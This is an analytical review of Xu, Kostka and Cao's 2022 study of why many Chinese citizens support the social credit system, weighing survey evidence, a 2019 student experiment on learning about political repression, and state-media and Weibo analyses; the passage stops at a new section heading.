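# Xu, Kostka and Cao on information control and public support for social credit in China

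## Social credit in China and the finding of high approval

China's social credit system (SCS) is a loose collection of national and local programmes through which officials record how people and firms behave and reward or punish them for it. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for it in 2014. Critics, many of them abroad, describe the SCS as a tool of surveillance and repression, yet large majorities of people surveyed in China have supported it. To explain this gap, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) argue in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, published in the *Journal of Politics*, that many citizens support the SCS partly because they do not know how the authorities can use it against political dissent.

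Xu Xu, a political scientist at Princeton University, studies digital surveillance and repression in authoritarian states. Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics at Freie Universität Berlin, works on digital transformation, environmental policy and political economy in China. Xun Cao, of Pennsylvania State University, works on political economy and environmental politics. In 2019, Kostka published the first opinion survey on social credit, and she partly revisits its result in the later article with Xu and Cao.

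### What social credit is

The idea of social credit began with commerce around the turn of the century, when Chinese officials and businesses were looking for ways to deal with counterfeit goods, chains of unpaid debt and widespread disregard for regulations, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*. The word "social" misleads English readers, who may think it refers to people's social lives. Planners adopted it in 2002 in place of "national" to signal that society, not the government, would build the system.

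The 2014 plan set a 2020 deadline for a national system. By 2018, 43 city governments had started pilots, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University centre on the Chinese economy. But practice differed from city to city, and no unified national framework or single national score for each citizen emerged.

The basic instruments of social credit are public blacklists, which name people or firms the authorities want to penalise, and redlists, which name those they want to reward. Someone on a blacklist may lose access to trains, hotels, loans, government jobs or good schools. Milder sanctions include limits on internet access and public shaming on billboards or social media. People on a redlist might pay less tax, as Kostka noted in Good Authority's *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?*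 (2019).

A few cities went further and gave residents points. The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas counted 19 city-run systems that combine rewards and punishments, among about 330 cities, according to a summary of their work by Stanford's SCCEI, *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*. They closely studied one of these cities, which they gave the pseudonym Meritown. Every adult there started with 1,000 points. A 2019 regulation contained 389 rules for adding or deducting points, 265 of them punitive, and sorted people into eight grades from AAA to D. A drunk-driving conviction dropped someone straight from AAA to B. Top scorers got perks such as discounted heating, while people with a D faced police monitoring.

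Little of this used advanced algorithms. Most local systems are platforms on which government offices share data, and in Meritown the staff of village and residential committees reported everyday matters such as how people disposed of their rubbish. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the Berlin China research institute MERICS, called the SCS the least digitised of the country's technology-driven monitoring programmes.

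Most of the rules concern ordinary wrongdoing, and two thirds of the offences that lost people points in Meritown were already covered by laws and regulations. But at least ten local governments have written rules against petitioners and protesters into their systems. (Petitioning means taking a complaint to the authorities. It is legal, but local officials often discourage it.) In Meritown, political acts made up a quarter of the 71 offences serious enough to lower a person's grade outright, more than any other category. The 2022 study is about this capacity to punish political acts, which is the repressive potential of the SCS.

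In 2019 China's economic planning agency ruled that cities could use citizens' scores only to reward people, and at the end of 2020 the central government restricted blacklisting to severe violations of the law. By 2026 cities had cancelled or quietly dropped most of their experiments with scoring citizens. The Supreme People's Court still keeps a blacklist of people who defy court orders, with about nine million names.

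The leadership is still pursuing the project, though its recent steps mostly concern companies. In March 2025 the central offices of the party and the government issued guidelines with 23 measures, according to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. The stated aim is a system with unified rules for all types of entities, according to the state magazine Beijing Review. New national rules on how to clear a bad record took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism* (2025) by the international law firm CMS. A day later the State Council's office released a plan for a unified evaluation of companies, which CMS expects to lead eventually to unified scoring. A national social credit law, in draft since 2022, had still not passed in mid-January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development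 Law*. A Chinese legal scholar has warned that adding artificial intelligence could turn the SCS into an instrument of mass surveillance, according to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026).

### Kostka's survey

Kostka ran her survey from February to April 2018, in the middle of the pilot period. She used river sampling, in which people who see an open invitation choose whether to take part. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *More than two thirds of Chinese take a positive view* (2018), a survey company showed the invitation to more than 350,000 people on apps, mobile websites and desktop pages. The sample was 2,209 respondents aged 14 to 65, who matched China's internet users in age, gender and region. The survey could not reach people who were offline. Fewer than one in 150 of those invited ended up in the sample, and matching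 on three traits does not show whether people who accept such an invitation think like those who ignore it.

The approval figure comes from a single question. Roelofs (2022) reused it in *China's Social Credit System*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, and worded it as how much the respondent would approve of a nationwide credit system. The five possible answers ranged from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve". Of Kostka's respondents, 80 percent approved (48.9 percent strongly), 19 percent were neutral, and 1.4 percent disapproved. Kostka suggested that the neutral group might include some unconvinced "doubters".

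Respondents' first-hand experience of social credit was mostly with commercial schemes. More than 80 percent used one, above all Sesame Credit, a voluntary app from Alibaba's financial arm that drew on customers' online behaviour and credit history. Kostka reported in MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* that only 7 percent believed they were in a government pilot. Yet 43 percent lived in one of the 42 localities that then had a pilot, and just 11 percent of these residents knew they were in it. The rounded percentages also suggest that about a third of the people who believed they were in a pilot lived outside those localities. So most of the approval came from people with no conscious experience of the government's side of the SCS.

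Kostka found the strongest approval among wealthier and better-educated city dwellers and among older respondents. She had expected the first group to be the sceptics, since earlier research had found that such people lean towards liberal views. Approval was 82 percent in urban areas and 68 percent in rural ones. In her regression, education had the strongest effect of the demographic traits, followed by income and location. In a separate study, summarised in SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, Liu also found that support was generally high and highest among the advantaged, although Communist Party members were less likely to support social credit surveillance and punishment.

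The first part of her explanation is that these groups gain most. About 40 percent of city dwellers in the survey said a high score let them skip the deposit on shared bicycles, cars and the like. Other perks, such as faster hotel check-in and better terms at the bank, were also more common in cities.

The second part is low trust, which 76 percent of respondents saw as a general problem in Chinese society. Kostka argued that in a country with toxic baby milk scandals and constant online fraud, people value the SCS as a source of reliable information about whom to deal with, and as a way to make up for weak courts, weak enforcement and an underdeveloped bank credit system. In line with this, 72 percent said a company's social credit assessment influenced what they bought. When asked who should run a nationwide system, 59 percent chose the central government and only 9 percent chose local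 governments.

The regression fits this account. The strongest predictors of approval included the beliefs that the scoring was fair, that social credit improved the quality of life and that it made people more accountable for their actions. Respondents' own scores made no significant difference. But these are correlations within one questionnaire, and someone who already likes the SCS will readily agree that it improves life, so they don't establish that perceived benefits produced the approval.

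Respondents seem to have worried little about surveillance, and many interviewees assumed that the security services could see their data anyway. But in *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, an article for the German political foundation FES, Kostka reported that almost one in five respondents had changed what they posted online to protect a score, and 17 percent had cut off contacts on social media. That is a lot of self-censorship, given that about 1 percent of respondents disapproved of the system. Kostka acknowledged that some respondents may have answered cautiously, but she thought this unlikely to explain the high approval, because half had expressed strong approval and 15 longer interviews gave similar results.

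### Asking students about concrete measures

Kostka's question named no particular policy, whereas Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020), in *What Do Young Chinese Think About Social Credit?*, described four measures from real pilots. Between December 2018 and April 2019, they used an anonymous online survey to ask 215 students at three universities in mainland China about these measures. For comparison, they also surveyed 227 students in Germany and 61 in Taiwan.

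The first measure targets people who ignore a court order to repay money. Before reaching them, callers hear a message that the person is on a blacklist and a request to persuade them to comply. The second uses cameras and facial recognition to identify traffic offenders and fine them on the spot. The third combines all kinds of behaviour, from paying bills promptly to sorting rubbish, into one score that determines, for instance, whether someone may book a high-speed train. The fourth uses a behavioural score to decide who can get a loan.

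Between 41 and 57 percent of the mainland students rated each measure positively or very positively. They liked the automatic traffic fines best and the telephone message least; 31 percent opposed the message, and 23 percent opposed the all-purpose score. The mainland students were still much more favourable than the respondents in Germany, where no measure got more than 19 percent approval. But these results are far from 80 percent in favour and 1 percent against.

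The choice of respondents may explain part of the difference. Kostka had found more approval among older people and among the well educated. Students are young but well educated, so their age and education would affect approval in opposite directions. The change of question probably matters more, because it is easier to favour a nationwide credit system in the abstract than a recorded message that shames a friend.

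The students' worries are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that citizens are comfortable with state monitoring. Of the risks listed in the survey, the mainland group worried most about government surveillance and government institutions putting their own interests first. They worried much less about data-sharing with private companies, even though Chinese official media discuss privacy almost entirely as a matter of corporate abuse.

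Rieger and colleagues considered three reasons why mainland students were nonetheless more favourable than Germans. One was culture. Taiwan provided a rough test because it is culturally close to the mainland but has a free press. Taiwanese ratings fell between those of the mainland and Germany, which suggests that culture explains only part of the gap. Another reason was low trust. When students could choose between a sure 3 euros and whatever share of 11 euros a stranger decided to give them, those from the mainland were the least willing to rely on the stranger. They also felt less safe at night. These findings support Kostka's second explanation with a different kind of measure.

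The remaining reason was censorship. Thirty percent of the mainland students had never seen or read anything in the media about the measures, twice the German share, even though China was the country introducing them. The Taiwanese figure was 29 percent, so censorship cannot be the only reason students had not heard of them. Rieger and colleagues then showed all the students a list of possible benefits and dangers and asked them to rate the all-purpose score again. Approval fell from 53 to 29 percent among the mainland students, did not change in Taiwan, and rose slightly in Germany.

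A drop of that size after a short, deliberately neutral text suggests that the first answers were based on very little information. However, every student read the same text, which covered both benefits and dangers, and there was no control group of mainland students who gave a second rating without reading it. The steady Taiwanese and German answers make it unlikely that being asked twice caused the drop, but the design cannot show which piece of information caused it, or whether political punishment had anything to do with it.

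Kostka herself noted in 2019 that official reporting and the limited room for debate might be contributing to the favourable opinions she found. The high approval therefore has two possible explanations. People in China may know that officials can use the SCS against petitioners and critics, and accept this because it also catches swindlers. Or they may never have heard of such uses, in which case the 80 percent who approved did so without knowing about the system's political side. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to choose at random who learns about the political uses and then compare the answers, as Xu and colleagues did with 750 students.

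## The experiment: telling students about political repression

Digital repression is less visible than police breaking up a protest in front of bystanders. When a local government uses its data to pick out one critic and bar that person from high-speed trains, hardly anyone else notices. People who have never criticised an official see only the part of the SCS that deals with debtors and bad drivers. Xu and colleagues argue that this targeting leaves many citizens unaware of the system's repressive potential, and that propaganda and censorship hide it further. They therefore expected participants who learned about the political uses of the SCS to support it less than those who didn't.

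### Three texts and a control group

The researchers ran a survey experiment in 2019 with 750 students at three elite universities in the east, north and west of China. According to SCCEI, they randomly divided the students into a control group and three groups that received information about the SCS before answering the questions.

One group read about social-order maintenance, the use of the SCS against ordinary wrongdoing. In their example, the authorities used the SCS to punish a drunk driver who had caused a traffic accident. Another group read about political repression, with an example in which the authorities punished a citizen who had criticised the government. The last group read about both uses. The researchers then compared the four groups' support for the SCS on a scale with a maximum of 10.

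Random assignment makes it possible to test whether learning about the political uses of the SCS changes support for it, which an ordinary opinion survey cannot do. People who already know about these uses probably differ from other people in many ways. They may, for instance, read foreign news because they distrust the government. If they support the SCS less, the reason may be their distrust rather than their knowledge. Random assignment places distrustful students in all four groups in similar numbers, so a clear difference in support between the groups must come from what they read. The earlier study by Rieger and colleagues did not compare randomly assigned groups.

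### A drop of about one point

Reading about political repression lowered students' support for social credit by 12 percent. If the reported average of 7.5 out of 10 is for the control group, support fell by about 0.9 points, to roughly 6.6. If it is for all 750 students, the control group's average must have been slightly higher, but the drop would still be about one point. Reading about social-order maintenance did not raise support.

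Students who had just read about the punishment of a government critic still supported the SCS on average. The drop in support was a little over a third of the distance between the average and the midpoint of the 0-to-10 scale. This fits the cautious version of the argument, in which ignorance explains part of the approval, but not the idea that approval would collapse if people knew about the repression, at least among these students and with this text.

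The same average drop could come from very different reactions. Support might have fallen by about a point among all students, or by four or five points among one in five of them while the rest did not change. The second pattern would probably worry a government more, because it would mean that the SCS had turned a minority of students into determined opponents.

The drop isn't directly comparable to the fall of 24 percentage points that Rieger and colleagues found, which looks larger. Their percentages count students who rated a measure positively, so the figure can fall sharply even if students only move from mildly positive to neutral. Their students also read about a range of dangers, not just political punishment.

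The fall in support was not obvious beforehand. Citizens may take a punishment as a sign that the government disapproves of an act, conclude that the act is harmful, and become more favourable to repression. A 2025 article in the *American Journal of Political Science* calls this the "authoritarian cue effect", according to Poliscidata, a website that summarises political science research. Students in the 2019 experiment could likewise have concluded that the critic deserved the punishment. Perhaps some did, but too few to offset the students whose support fell.

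### The driver and the critic

The drunk driver example makes the result easier to interpret. In both examples, the authorities use the SCS to punish someone. If students disliked such punishment in general, the drunk driver example should have lowered their support too. Xu and colleagues report that support dropped after students were told about political repression, so the experiment shows that repression, rather than punishment in general, lowers support.

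Other research also suggests that people accept punishment when they think the target has earned it. Liu's survey of 1,173 urban adults in early 2020, summarised by SCCEI, found support for the punishments as well as the rewards. Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing* cites a similar result from four European democracies, where people in an experiment were more willing to support extensive state surveillance when it targeted potential criminals.

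The two examples differ in more than politics. The driver broke the law and caused an accident, while the critic only said something. Students may object to punishing any harmless behaviour, political or not. A text about someone who lost points for sorting rubbish badly would help to separate these explanations, because the offence is trivial and unrelated to dissent.

There are some signs that non-political uses can put people off too. Of the four measures in the survey by Rieger and colleagues, mainland students least liked the telephone message that shames debtors. *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, by Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025; a different Xu), varied whether people read about the monitoring of financial or of social behaviour, and Guo and Kostka note that learning about the monitoring of social behaviour was associated with lower support. The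 2019 result therefore doesn't show that Chinese citizens will accept any non-political use of the SCS.

### New information or a reminder

SCCEI's summary attributes the stronger reaction of some students to the "shock value" of new information, but it also calls the repression text "a simple reminder" of the system's repressive function. New information changes what people believe, whereas a reminder brings to mind something they already believe, so that it counts for more in their next answer. Researchers call the effect of a reminder priming. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide from a network of political scientists, defines a priming experiment as one that makes a particular topic salient in the respondent's mind.

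Average support would drop in the same way whether the text gave students new information or reminded them of repression they knew about but weren't thinking about when they answered. Only new information fits Xu and colleagues' explanation, which is that people don't know about the repression. Information control could still matter if the text worked as a reminder, since a topic that never appears in the news is easy to forget.

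The repression text reduced support for social credit more among students who relied only on state media than among those who also used other sources. This difference is the best evidence that the text was news to some students. Xu and colleagues interpret it to mean that the first group knew less beforehand, so the information shocked them more.

This makes sense because a reminder should work best on students who had already come across reports of political punishment, and those with other sources of information were more likely to have done so. One might also have expected students who relied on state media to be more loyal and to dismiss the text.

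Still, this part of the evidence is weaker than the main result. The texts were assigned at random, but students chose their own media, so those who used only state media may also have differed in family background, interest in politics or trust in the authorities, any of which could have made them react more strongly. They may also have been more supportive to begin with, as the observational surveys suggest, which would have left more room for their support to fall. Comparisons between subgroups are also imprecise. Even when two subgroups are equally large, the margin of error for the difference between their reactions is about twice that for the overall effect.

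A later experiment by Guo and Kostka points in the other direction, since some of the strongest reactions came from better-educated people and frequent readers of foreign news. They also question using education or news sources as a stand-in for awareness, and argue against assuming that people under an authoritarian government know either everything or nothing about digital control. For example, someone may have heard that officials monitor chat messages without connecting this to social credit. That person would already know some of what the repression text describes and would learn the rest from it.

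A more direct test would first ask people whether they think officials use the SCS against critics, and then tell a random half of them about such cases. If the text lowers support by informing people, support should fall mainly among those who had answered no. The study of the authoritarian cue effect used a related design, a belief-correction experiment, in which researchers correct people's beliefs and see whether their attitudes change. Guo and Kostka instead asked respondents to imagine being a fictional character, so that their knowledge of real policies would interfere less.

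The text may also have changed what students believed about other people. A student who reads about a punished critic in a university survey might conclude that doubts about the SCS are more common, or safer to mention, than she had thought. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, an experiment on short political videos in China, shows how much such beliefs can matter. Videos critical of a law raised people's willingness to send the government oppositional feedback by 6.6 percentage points, or 58 percent relative to the control group. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how many others had a negative view of the law's critics. Sending feedback carries more risk than giving a rating in a survey, so beliefs about others may have played a smaller role among the 750 students. But their drop in support need not come entirely from a new belief about what the SCS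 does.

### Why the social-order text made no difference

The social-order result more likely reflects students' earlier exposure to propaganda about the SCS than a failure of that propaganda. State media overwhelmingly present the SCS as a means of building trust and keeping order, so almost everyone in the control group had probably absorbed that message long before the survey. The experiment therefore measured the effect of hearing the message once more. To judge whether the propaganda had worked, one would need to know how much support the SCS would have among people who had never heard the message, which the experiment could not show.

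The high starting point may also have contributed. Students who already rated the SCS 9 or 10 had little or no room to move up, although an average of 7.5 means that many others had room.

Respondents in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers want to hear and answer accordingly. If the students had done this, the favourable text would probably have raised support just as the repression text lowered it, but only the repression text had an effect. This doesn't rule out the problem, since students might have found the purpose of the repression text easier to guess, but it makes a general wish to please the researchers an unlikely explanation.

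SCCEI also concludes that support may be hard to recover once people learn about social credit's repressive potential. The social-order result is weak evidence for this, because it shows only that more praise does little for students who have not just read about repression. To find out whether praise would win back students who have, researchers would have to reassure them after they read about it and then measure their support again.

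The group that read about both uses comes closest to that situation and to real life, since local systems punish drunk drivers and petitioners under the same rules. SCCEI gives no separate figure for this group. Research on censorship suggests that reading about both uses could soften the reaction. In a survey experiment summarised by Poliscidata, people who learned that the authorities censored both political and non-political content supported censorship more than people who learned only about political censorship. The proposed reason is that censoring everyday material makes censorship as a whole seem normal. If social credit works the same way, a citizen who learns about the critic along with a long list of swindlers and reckless drivers would be less troubled than a student who reads about the critic alone.

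### From three universities to the country

Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups reliable, but the students weren't typical of China. They were young, highly educated and selected by some of the country's most competitive universities. Rieger and colleagues argue that such people are worth studying because the party-state cares particularly about what urban, educated young people think. That is a good reason to want to know their views, but it doesn't justify assuming that farmers or pensioners would show the same drop of 0.9 points.

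It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller among the wider public. If elite students know more about politics than most people, they learned less from the text, and the public might react more strongly. But elite students may also care more about the freedom to criticise, in which case the public would react less. Their support for social credit may also have had more room to fall, given the strong support among the better educated that Kostka found in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019).

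Students read a short text built around one example. They could learn from it that officials can punish a critic through the SCS, but not how often this happens. Only some local systems had rules against petitioners and protesters, so a student who read about one case may have pictured something much more common. In that sense, the experiment measures the effect of learning from a vivid example that such punishment is possible. Fuller knowledge of the SCS might have lowered support by less, or by more if students had learned how heavily a city like Meritown punished political acts.

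The students answered soon after reading, when the punished critic was still fresh in their minds. Opinions formed this way often fade, particularly when the news again covers only the benefits. A second survey some weeks later would show how much of the drop in support lasted. It would also help show whether the text reminded students of something they already knew or gave them a new belief, because the effect of a reminder should fade faster.

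Outside an experiment, people also choose what to read. Guo and Kostka point to earlier research in which citizens under heavy censorship showed little demand for uncensored information. *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, a study of Chinese citizens' reactions to foreign criticism over COVID-19, found that nationalists tended to avoid the criticism, and that people who would have avoided it became more favourable to their government when they saw it anyway. The criticism had no effect on those who chose to read it. Foreign criticism is more likely to provoke a defensive reaction than a text in a university survey, and the study suggests that criticism may be more effective on subjects where people have not yet made up their minds. Social credit in 2019 was probably such a subject for many students. But if the same information had reached the public through a foreign newspaper, some readers might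 have become more supportive of the SCS.

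## State media and what they imply for the 2019 result

The drop in support among the 750 students matters for the rest of China only if many people there have never heard what the students read. Xu and colleagues expect that many haven't, because they think targeted punishment, propaganda and censorship hide the political uses of the SCS and leave citizens to judge it by the part they know about. The evidence is good for some of these steps and weak for others.

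### Punishment that few people see

The evidence that officials use social credit against dissent consists largely of written rules, which don't show how often officials apply them. SCCEI calls such repression common because at least ten local governments have included penalties for petitioners or protesters in their systems. "Common" is a strong word here, since ten governments would make up only between a sixth and a quarter of the city pilots, even if all ten ran one. There were 43 city pilots by 2018, and Fu and Hou count at least 62.

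Researchers could find these rules, so the rules can't have been very secret. But few people read municipal scoring regulations, and Fu and Hou note that many residents of pilot cities don't know that a local system exists. They rely partly on Kostka's 2019 article for this, so it doesn't independently confirm her finding. Their observation supports the idea that people know little about the political penalties, but it also suggests a simpler reason than concealment, which is that many residents don't know about the programme at all.

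Even people who hear of a punishment may not recognise it as political. Pan, Xu and Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton (one of them Xu Xu), studied why authoritarian governments charge opponents with non-political crimes. In their survey experiment, such charges lowered respondents' opinion of the dissident's morals, made them less willing to dissent on the dissident's behalf, and raised their support for the repression.

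Social credit lends itself to this kind of disguise because a petitioner and a fraudster can both be recorded as "untrustworthy". In the nationwide survey that Xu and colleagues used, 62 percent of respondents said they would see a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them. People who react this way may not ask what lowered the score.

Other evidence suggests that citizens notice at least some forms of digital control. Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* uses a national survey of nearly 11,000 people that was under way in August 2015, when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people. Online surveillance and censorship increased tenfold immediately afterwards. People interviewed just after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than those interviewed just before.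 Citizens also felt less secure doing either in provinces with more surveillance capacity.

Many people therefore seem to sense that the authorities are watching and that speaking out is risky, much like Kostka's interviewees, who assumed that the security services could see their data. But they may not know that a social credit record can be part of the punishment.

### What the state media report

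Xu and colleagues collected 646 articles and television scripts that mentioned "social credit" from China's three most important state media outlets, and classified them by hand. Only 2.8 percent, or about 18 items, were negative. The others praised the social credit system for building trust and maintaining order, or gave neutral facts. Only one of the negative items mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence.

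That single sentence is more informative than the 2.8 percent figure. A negative report might be about a data leak or an unfair penalty for a late payment, so readers could have seen far more criticism without learning that officials could punish protesters. Someone who read all 646 items would have learned almost nothing about this. Meritown, which heavily penalizes political acts, may not be typical, but it shows how much a diligent reader of state media could miss.

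The count covers three outlets, and local newspapers, commercial news sites or social media may have reported more. It would also miss a story about a blacklisted protester that never used the words "social credit". The count can't separate propaganda from censorship either. A report may be missing because an official banned it, an editor thought it too risky to commission, or no journalist heard of the case.

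### Little criticism on Weibo

If censorship were the main factor, we would expect to see traces of it on social media, where ordinary users also write. In *Protecting society from itself*, Steinhardt and Göbel (2026) looked at almost 72,500 posts about social credit published between 2014 and 2021 on Sina Weibo, a large Chinese microblogging platform, and hand-coded a random sample of over 1,500. They found little criticism of the SCS over privacy or control, but systematic deletion after publication did not explain its scarcity. There was only anecdotal evidence that some critical posts had disappeared after attracting attention.

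This weakens the simplest version of the censorship argument, in which citizens write criticism and censors take it down. Censorship could still limit criticism in other ways. A platform can block a post before it appears, and users who expect trouble may not write one. If censors mainly remove posts that start to spread, a few deletions could also keep criticism from a large audience. But it is just as possible that most users had no complaint, or didn't find the subject interesting enough to write about.

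The posts also show how official accounts justified the SCS. They mostly described a society in anomie, where people no longer respect common rules, and offered surveillance as the remedy. State-affiliated accounts often attached this message to news stories about someone behaving dishonestly or rudely.

Posts of this kind drew more responses when they highlighted punishment or fraud, and private accounts repeated the message to some extent. A comment or a repost can be hostile, so a strong response doesn't prove agreement. Still, Steinhardt and Göbel conclude that the state's argument had some success. Their findings suggest that citizens accept the official justification most readily when it concerns cheats and their punishment, which many people probably care about even without propaganda.

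### Where people heard about social credit

Xu and colleagues also found that support for social credit was higher among people who knew about it through state media. This was true both in the survey of the 750 students, which contained the experiment, and in a nationwide online survey of 2,028 internet users. In the nationwide survey, people with low trust in others also tended to support social credit more, because they believed it could make society more trustworthy.

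The link with state media would appear if propaganda works, but it would also appear if propaganda had no effect, because people who like the government are more likely to watch its news and to approve of its policies. Liu's survey of urban residents found that people with more trust in the central government and the political system were more likely to support social credit, according to SCCEI. Such trust could lead people both to watch the evening news on state television and to support social credit. Researchers can compare people with similar levels of trust, age and education, but they can't be sure they have measured every difference that matters.

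The experiment avoids this problem for one step of the argument. Because participants were randomly assigned to read about the punished critic, the 12 percent drop shows that information about repression can lower support. The experiment doesn't show why people lacked that information. State media may have left out the political penalties, or people may pay no attention to politics and would not have read about the penalties anyway. To test the effect of state media directly, researchers would have to change what people read or watch over a longer period, for example by giving a randomly chosen group free access to other news.

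The experiment also makes it less likely that state media raised support mainly by praising the SCS. If they had, the text about the drunk driver might have raised support too, but it had no effect, perhaps because the message was already familiar. State media may also maintain support through what they leave out, which would fit both the experiment and the news count. Alternatively, their audience may have been more favourable from the start.

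It is unclear whether the 2,028 internet users were among the 2,209 people whom Kostka surveyed in 2018. If they were, the nationwide result is a new analysis of old data and adds no independent support. Xu's *Replication Data* for the article distinguishes the nationwide survey from the one of students, but neither its description nor the article's abstract gives a date or mentions Kostka's survey. The different sample sizes suggest two surveys, but researchers often drop respondents who skipped questions, and dropping 181 of Kostka's respondents would leave exactly 2,028. It would therefore be unwise to count the 2,028 as a second sample that confirms the first.

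### What changes in Kostka's finding

None of this contradicts the 80 percent approval that Kostka measured. The students' average support was also high, although the two scales are not comparable. The role of low trust also holds up, since it appears again in the survey of 2,028 internet users.

Kostka's respondents may have been right that social credit helped them avoid dishonest sellers or skip a deposit. But someone can value these benefits without having any view on the punishment of petitioners, because they have never heard about it. The 80 percent approval therefore isn't evidence that Chinese citizens have weighed political repression against safer shopping and accepted the bargain. Some may have, but the experiment suggests that others would have approved less if they had known more. It can't show how many, because it measured an average drop among elite students.

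Kostka argued in 2019 that well-educated and wealthy citizens approved of social credit because they saw it in terms of benefits and honest dealing instead of lost privacy. The 2022 article reports that three major state outlets often praised the system for similar reasons and rarely criticised it, so this view may reflect news coverage as well as personal experience.

Even low trust may be partly a product of propaganda. State-affiliated accounts on Weibo used cases of bad behaviour to argue that society needed more surveillance. Readers who constantly see such cases may come to trust strangers less and want surveillance more. This is only a possibility, because Steinhardt and Göbel studied the posts and not their readers' trust. China's food scandals and online fraud gave people plenty of reason for distrust anyway.

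Kostka had expected approval to be fragile, mainly because of how the SCS might develop. In 2019 she wrote for Good Authority that attitudes could shift if the programmes took on a broader set of punishments. For MERICS, she added that approval was unlikely to stay so high once people experienced unfairness or could not understand how officials had judged them. Some of her interviewees already worried that the same standards might not apply to powerful people. The later experiment suggests that approval could fall even if the SCS stayed the same, if people learned what some local governments had already written into their rules.

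### Why educated city dwellers approved most

Kostka found that approval was highest among educated and wealthy people in cities. This fits poorly with the argument that people approve because they lack information, since those with the best access to information should then approve least.

Part of the answer is that education is a poor measure of what someone knows about repression. A lawyer in Shanghai may be able to read foreign newspapers but never do so, and may follow state media more closely than a farmer does. Liu's survey asked about media use as well as education. Better-educated people were more supportive of social credit, as in Kostka's survey, while those who used foreign media were less supportive of its surveillance. The foreign media result fits Xu and colleagues' argument, although people who seek out foreign news may already have been more critical.

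Educated city dwellers also have less to fear. Liu suggests that officials enforce surveillance and punishment disproportionately against poor and marginalised people, even when the rules nominally treat everyone alike. Well-off residents may therefore expect social credit to discipline other people. The most common reasons Liu's respondents gave for supporting it included gaps in the legal system and the need to control unruly parts of the population.

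Kostka's explanation was that this group enjoys more of the benefits, such as deposit-free rentals. Liu's survey results are harder to reconcile with that, because people with experience of commercial schemes such as Sesame Credit generally did not support either the surveillance or the punishments in government-run systems. They may have liked the perks of a voluntary app but not wanted the state to score them.

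Guo and Kostka found strong reactions among better-educated people, which also suggests that some of them had not known about such measures beforehand, or had known but not taken them into account.

Given these findings, missing information could raise approval among educated people even though they approve more than others. But it can't be the main reason they approve more. Personal benefit and the expectation that punishment will fall on others explain the difference better.

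### Reasons to accept monitoring even when people know of it

Closeness to the party-state also matters. In Liu's survey, Communist Party members and people whose relatives worked for government or political institutions were less likely than other respondents to support social credit. If official messages were all that mattered, we would expect party members to be among its keenest supporters.

Liu points out in *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit* that many local systems are stricter with people who work for the state. In Rongcheng, a city in Shandong with a well-known scoring system, the party committee gives party members an additional score that requires, for instance, regular volunteer work. People with middling ties to the party-state thus face extra scrutiny but lack the power to escape it. They may also know more about how the SCS works, which would fit the argument about missing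 information. Liu's survey cannot show whether this knowledge or the extra burden made them less supportive.

Undisguised surveillance also has considerable support. In a nationally representative survey in 2018, 82 percent of Chinese citizens supported video surveillance in public places, 61 percent supported monitoring email and the internet, and more than half supported collecting intelligence on everyone in the country. Interviewers chose homes at random, so the results do not depend on who clicks on an online invitation. Support was higher among people who valued social stability and were satisfied with the government. Trust in other people made no clear difference, although it did in the survey of 2,028 internet users. Low trust may therefore matter more for support of a system presented as a way to identify trustworthy people than for support of cameras.

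These answers show that many citizens accept surveillance even when a question describes it openly. The questions did not mention punishing critics, so the answers don't show whether the same people would accept that.

Xu offers another reason people might accept digital surveillance. He argues that people resent surveillance when they sense another person intruding on their lives, as with an informer among their neighbours, and that cameras and software don't give them that feeling. He tested this with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Some read about digital surveillance of a campus issue, others about surveillance by people, and a control group read about neither.

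Surveillance by people clearly reduced the students' trust in others and their belief in the government's legitimacy. Digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no statistically significant effect on legitimacy. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to express political views or protest. The students had just learned about the surveillance, so ignorance can't explain their mild reaction to the digital kind.

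This explanation fits social credit less well than it fits cameras, because local committee staff reported on residents in places like Meritown. It is also compatible with Xu and colleagues' argument, since people may not mind a computer collecting their data but still object when officials use the data to punish someone for an opinion.

Liu came closest to asking about this directly in his survey. In each of his eight questions on surveillance, he told respondents that some localities had included a certain kind of behaviour in their systems, then asked how far they supported this. According to SCCEI, 75 percent supported recording misbehaviour on trains, 59 percent supported recording how people sort their rubbish, and 49 percent supported recording protesting or petitioning.

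The lower figure agrees with the experiment, in which political uses were the unpopular ones. But about half of these urban respondents supported the recording of protests and petitions when the question's wording made clear that it happened, so missing information can't explain their answers. However, recording a protest is milder than punishing the protester, and some respondents may have been cautious about saying no.

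Wording probably matters as well. SCCEI reports that 74 percent supported recording people who spread rumours online. Liu's own summary gives only "over 40%", possibly because that figure counts only strong support. Chinese officials can use the word "rumour" for false health advice or for news they would rather suppress. A respondent who is thinking of false health advice may approve of a rule that also covers such news. Similarly, respondents in the study by Pan and colleagues were more willing to support punishing a dissident when the charge was not political.

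## Later experiments and the problem of hidden opinions

The drop in support among 750 students comes from a single survey in 2019. Since then, four research teams have run similar experiments with larger samples, three of them in China. Only one team asked about the SCS itself. The other three asked about cameras and phone tracking, about government data collection in general, or about a system they had made up. Their experiments can show whether people turn against digital control when they read about its political side, but not whether the same is true of social credit.

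### Foreign criticism of social credit

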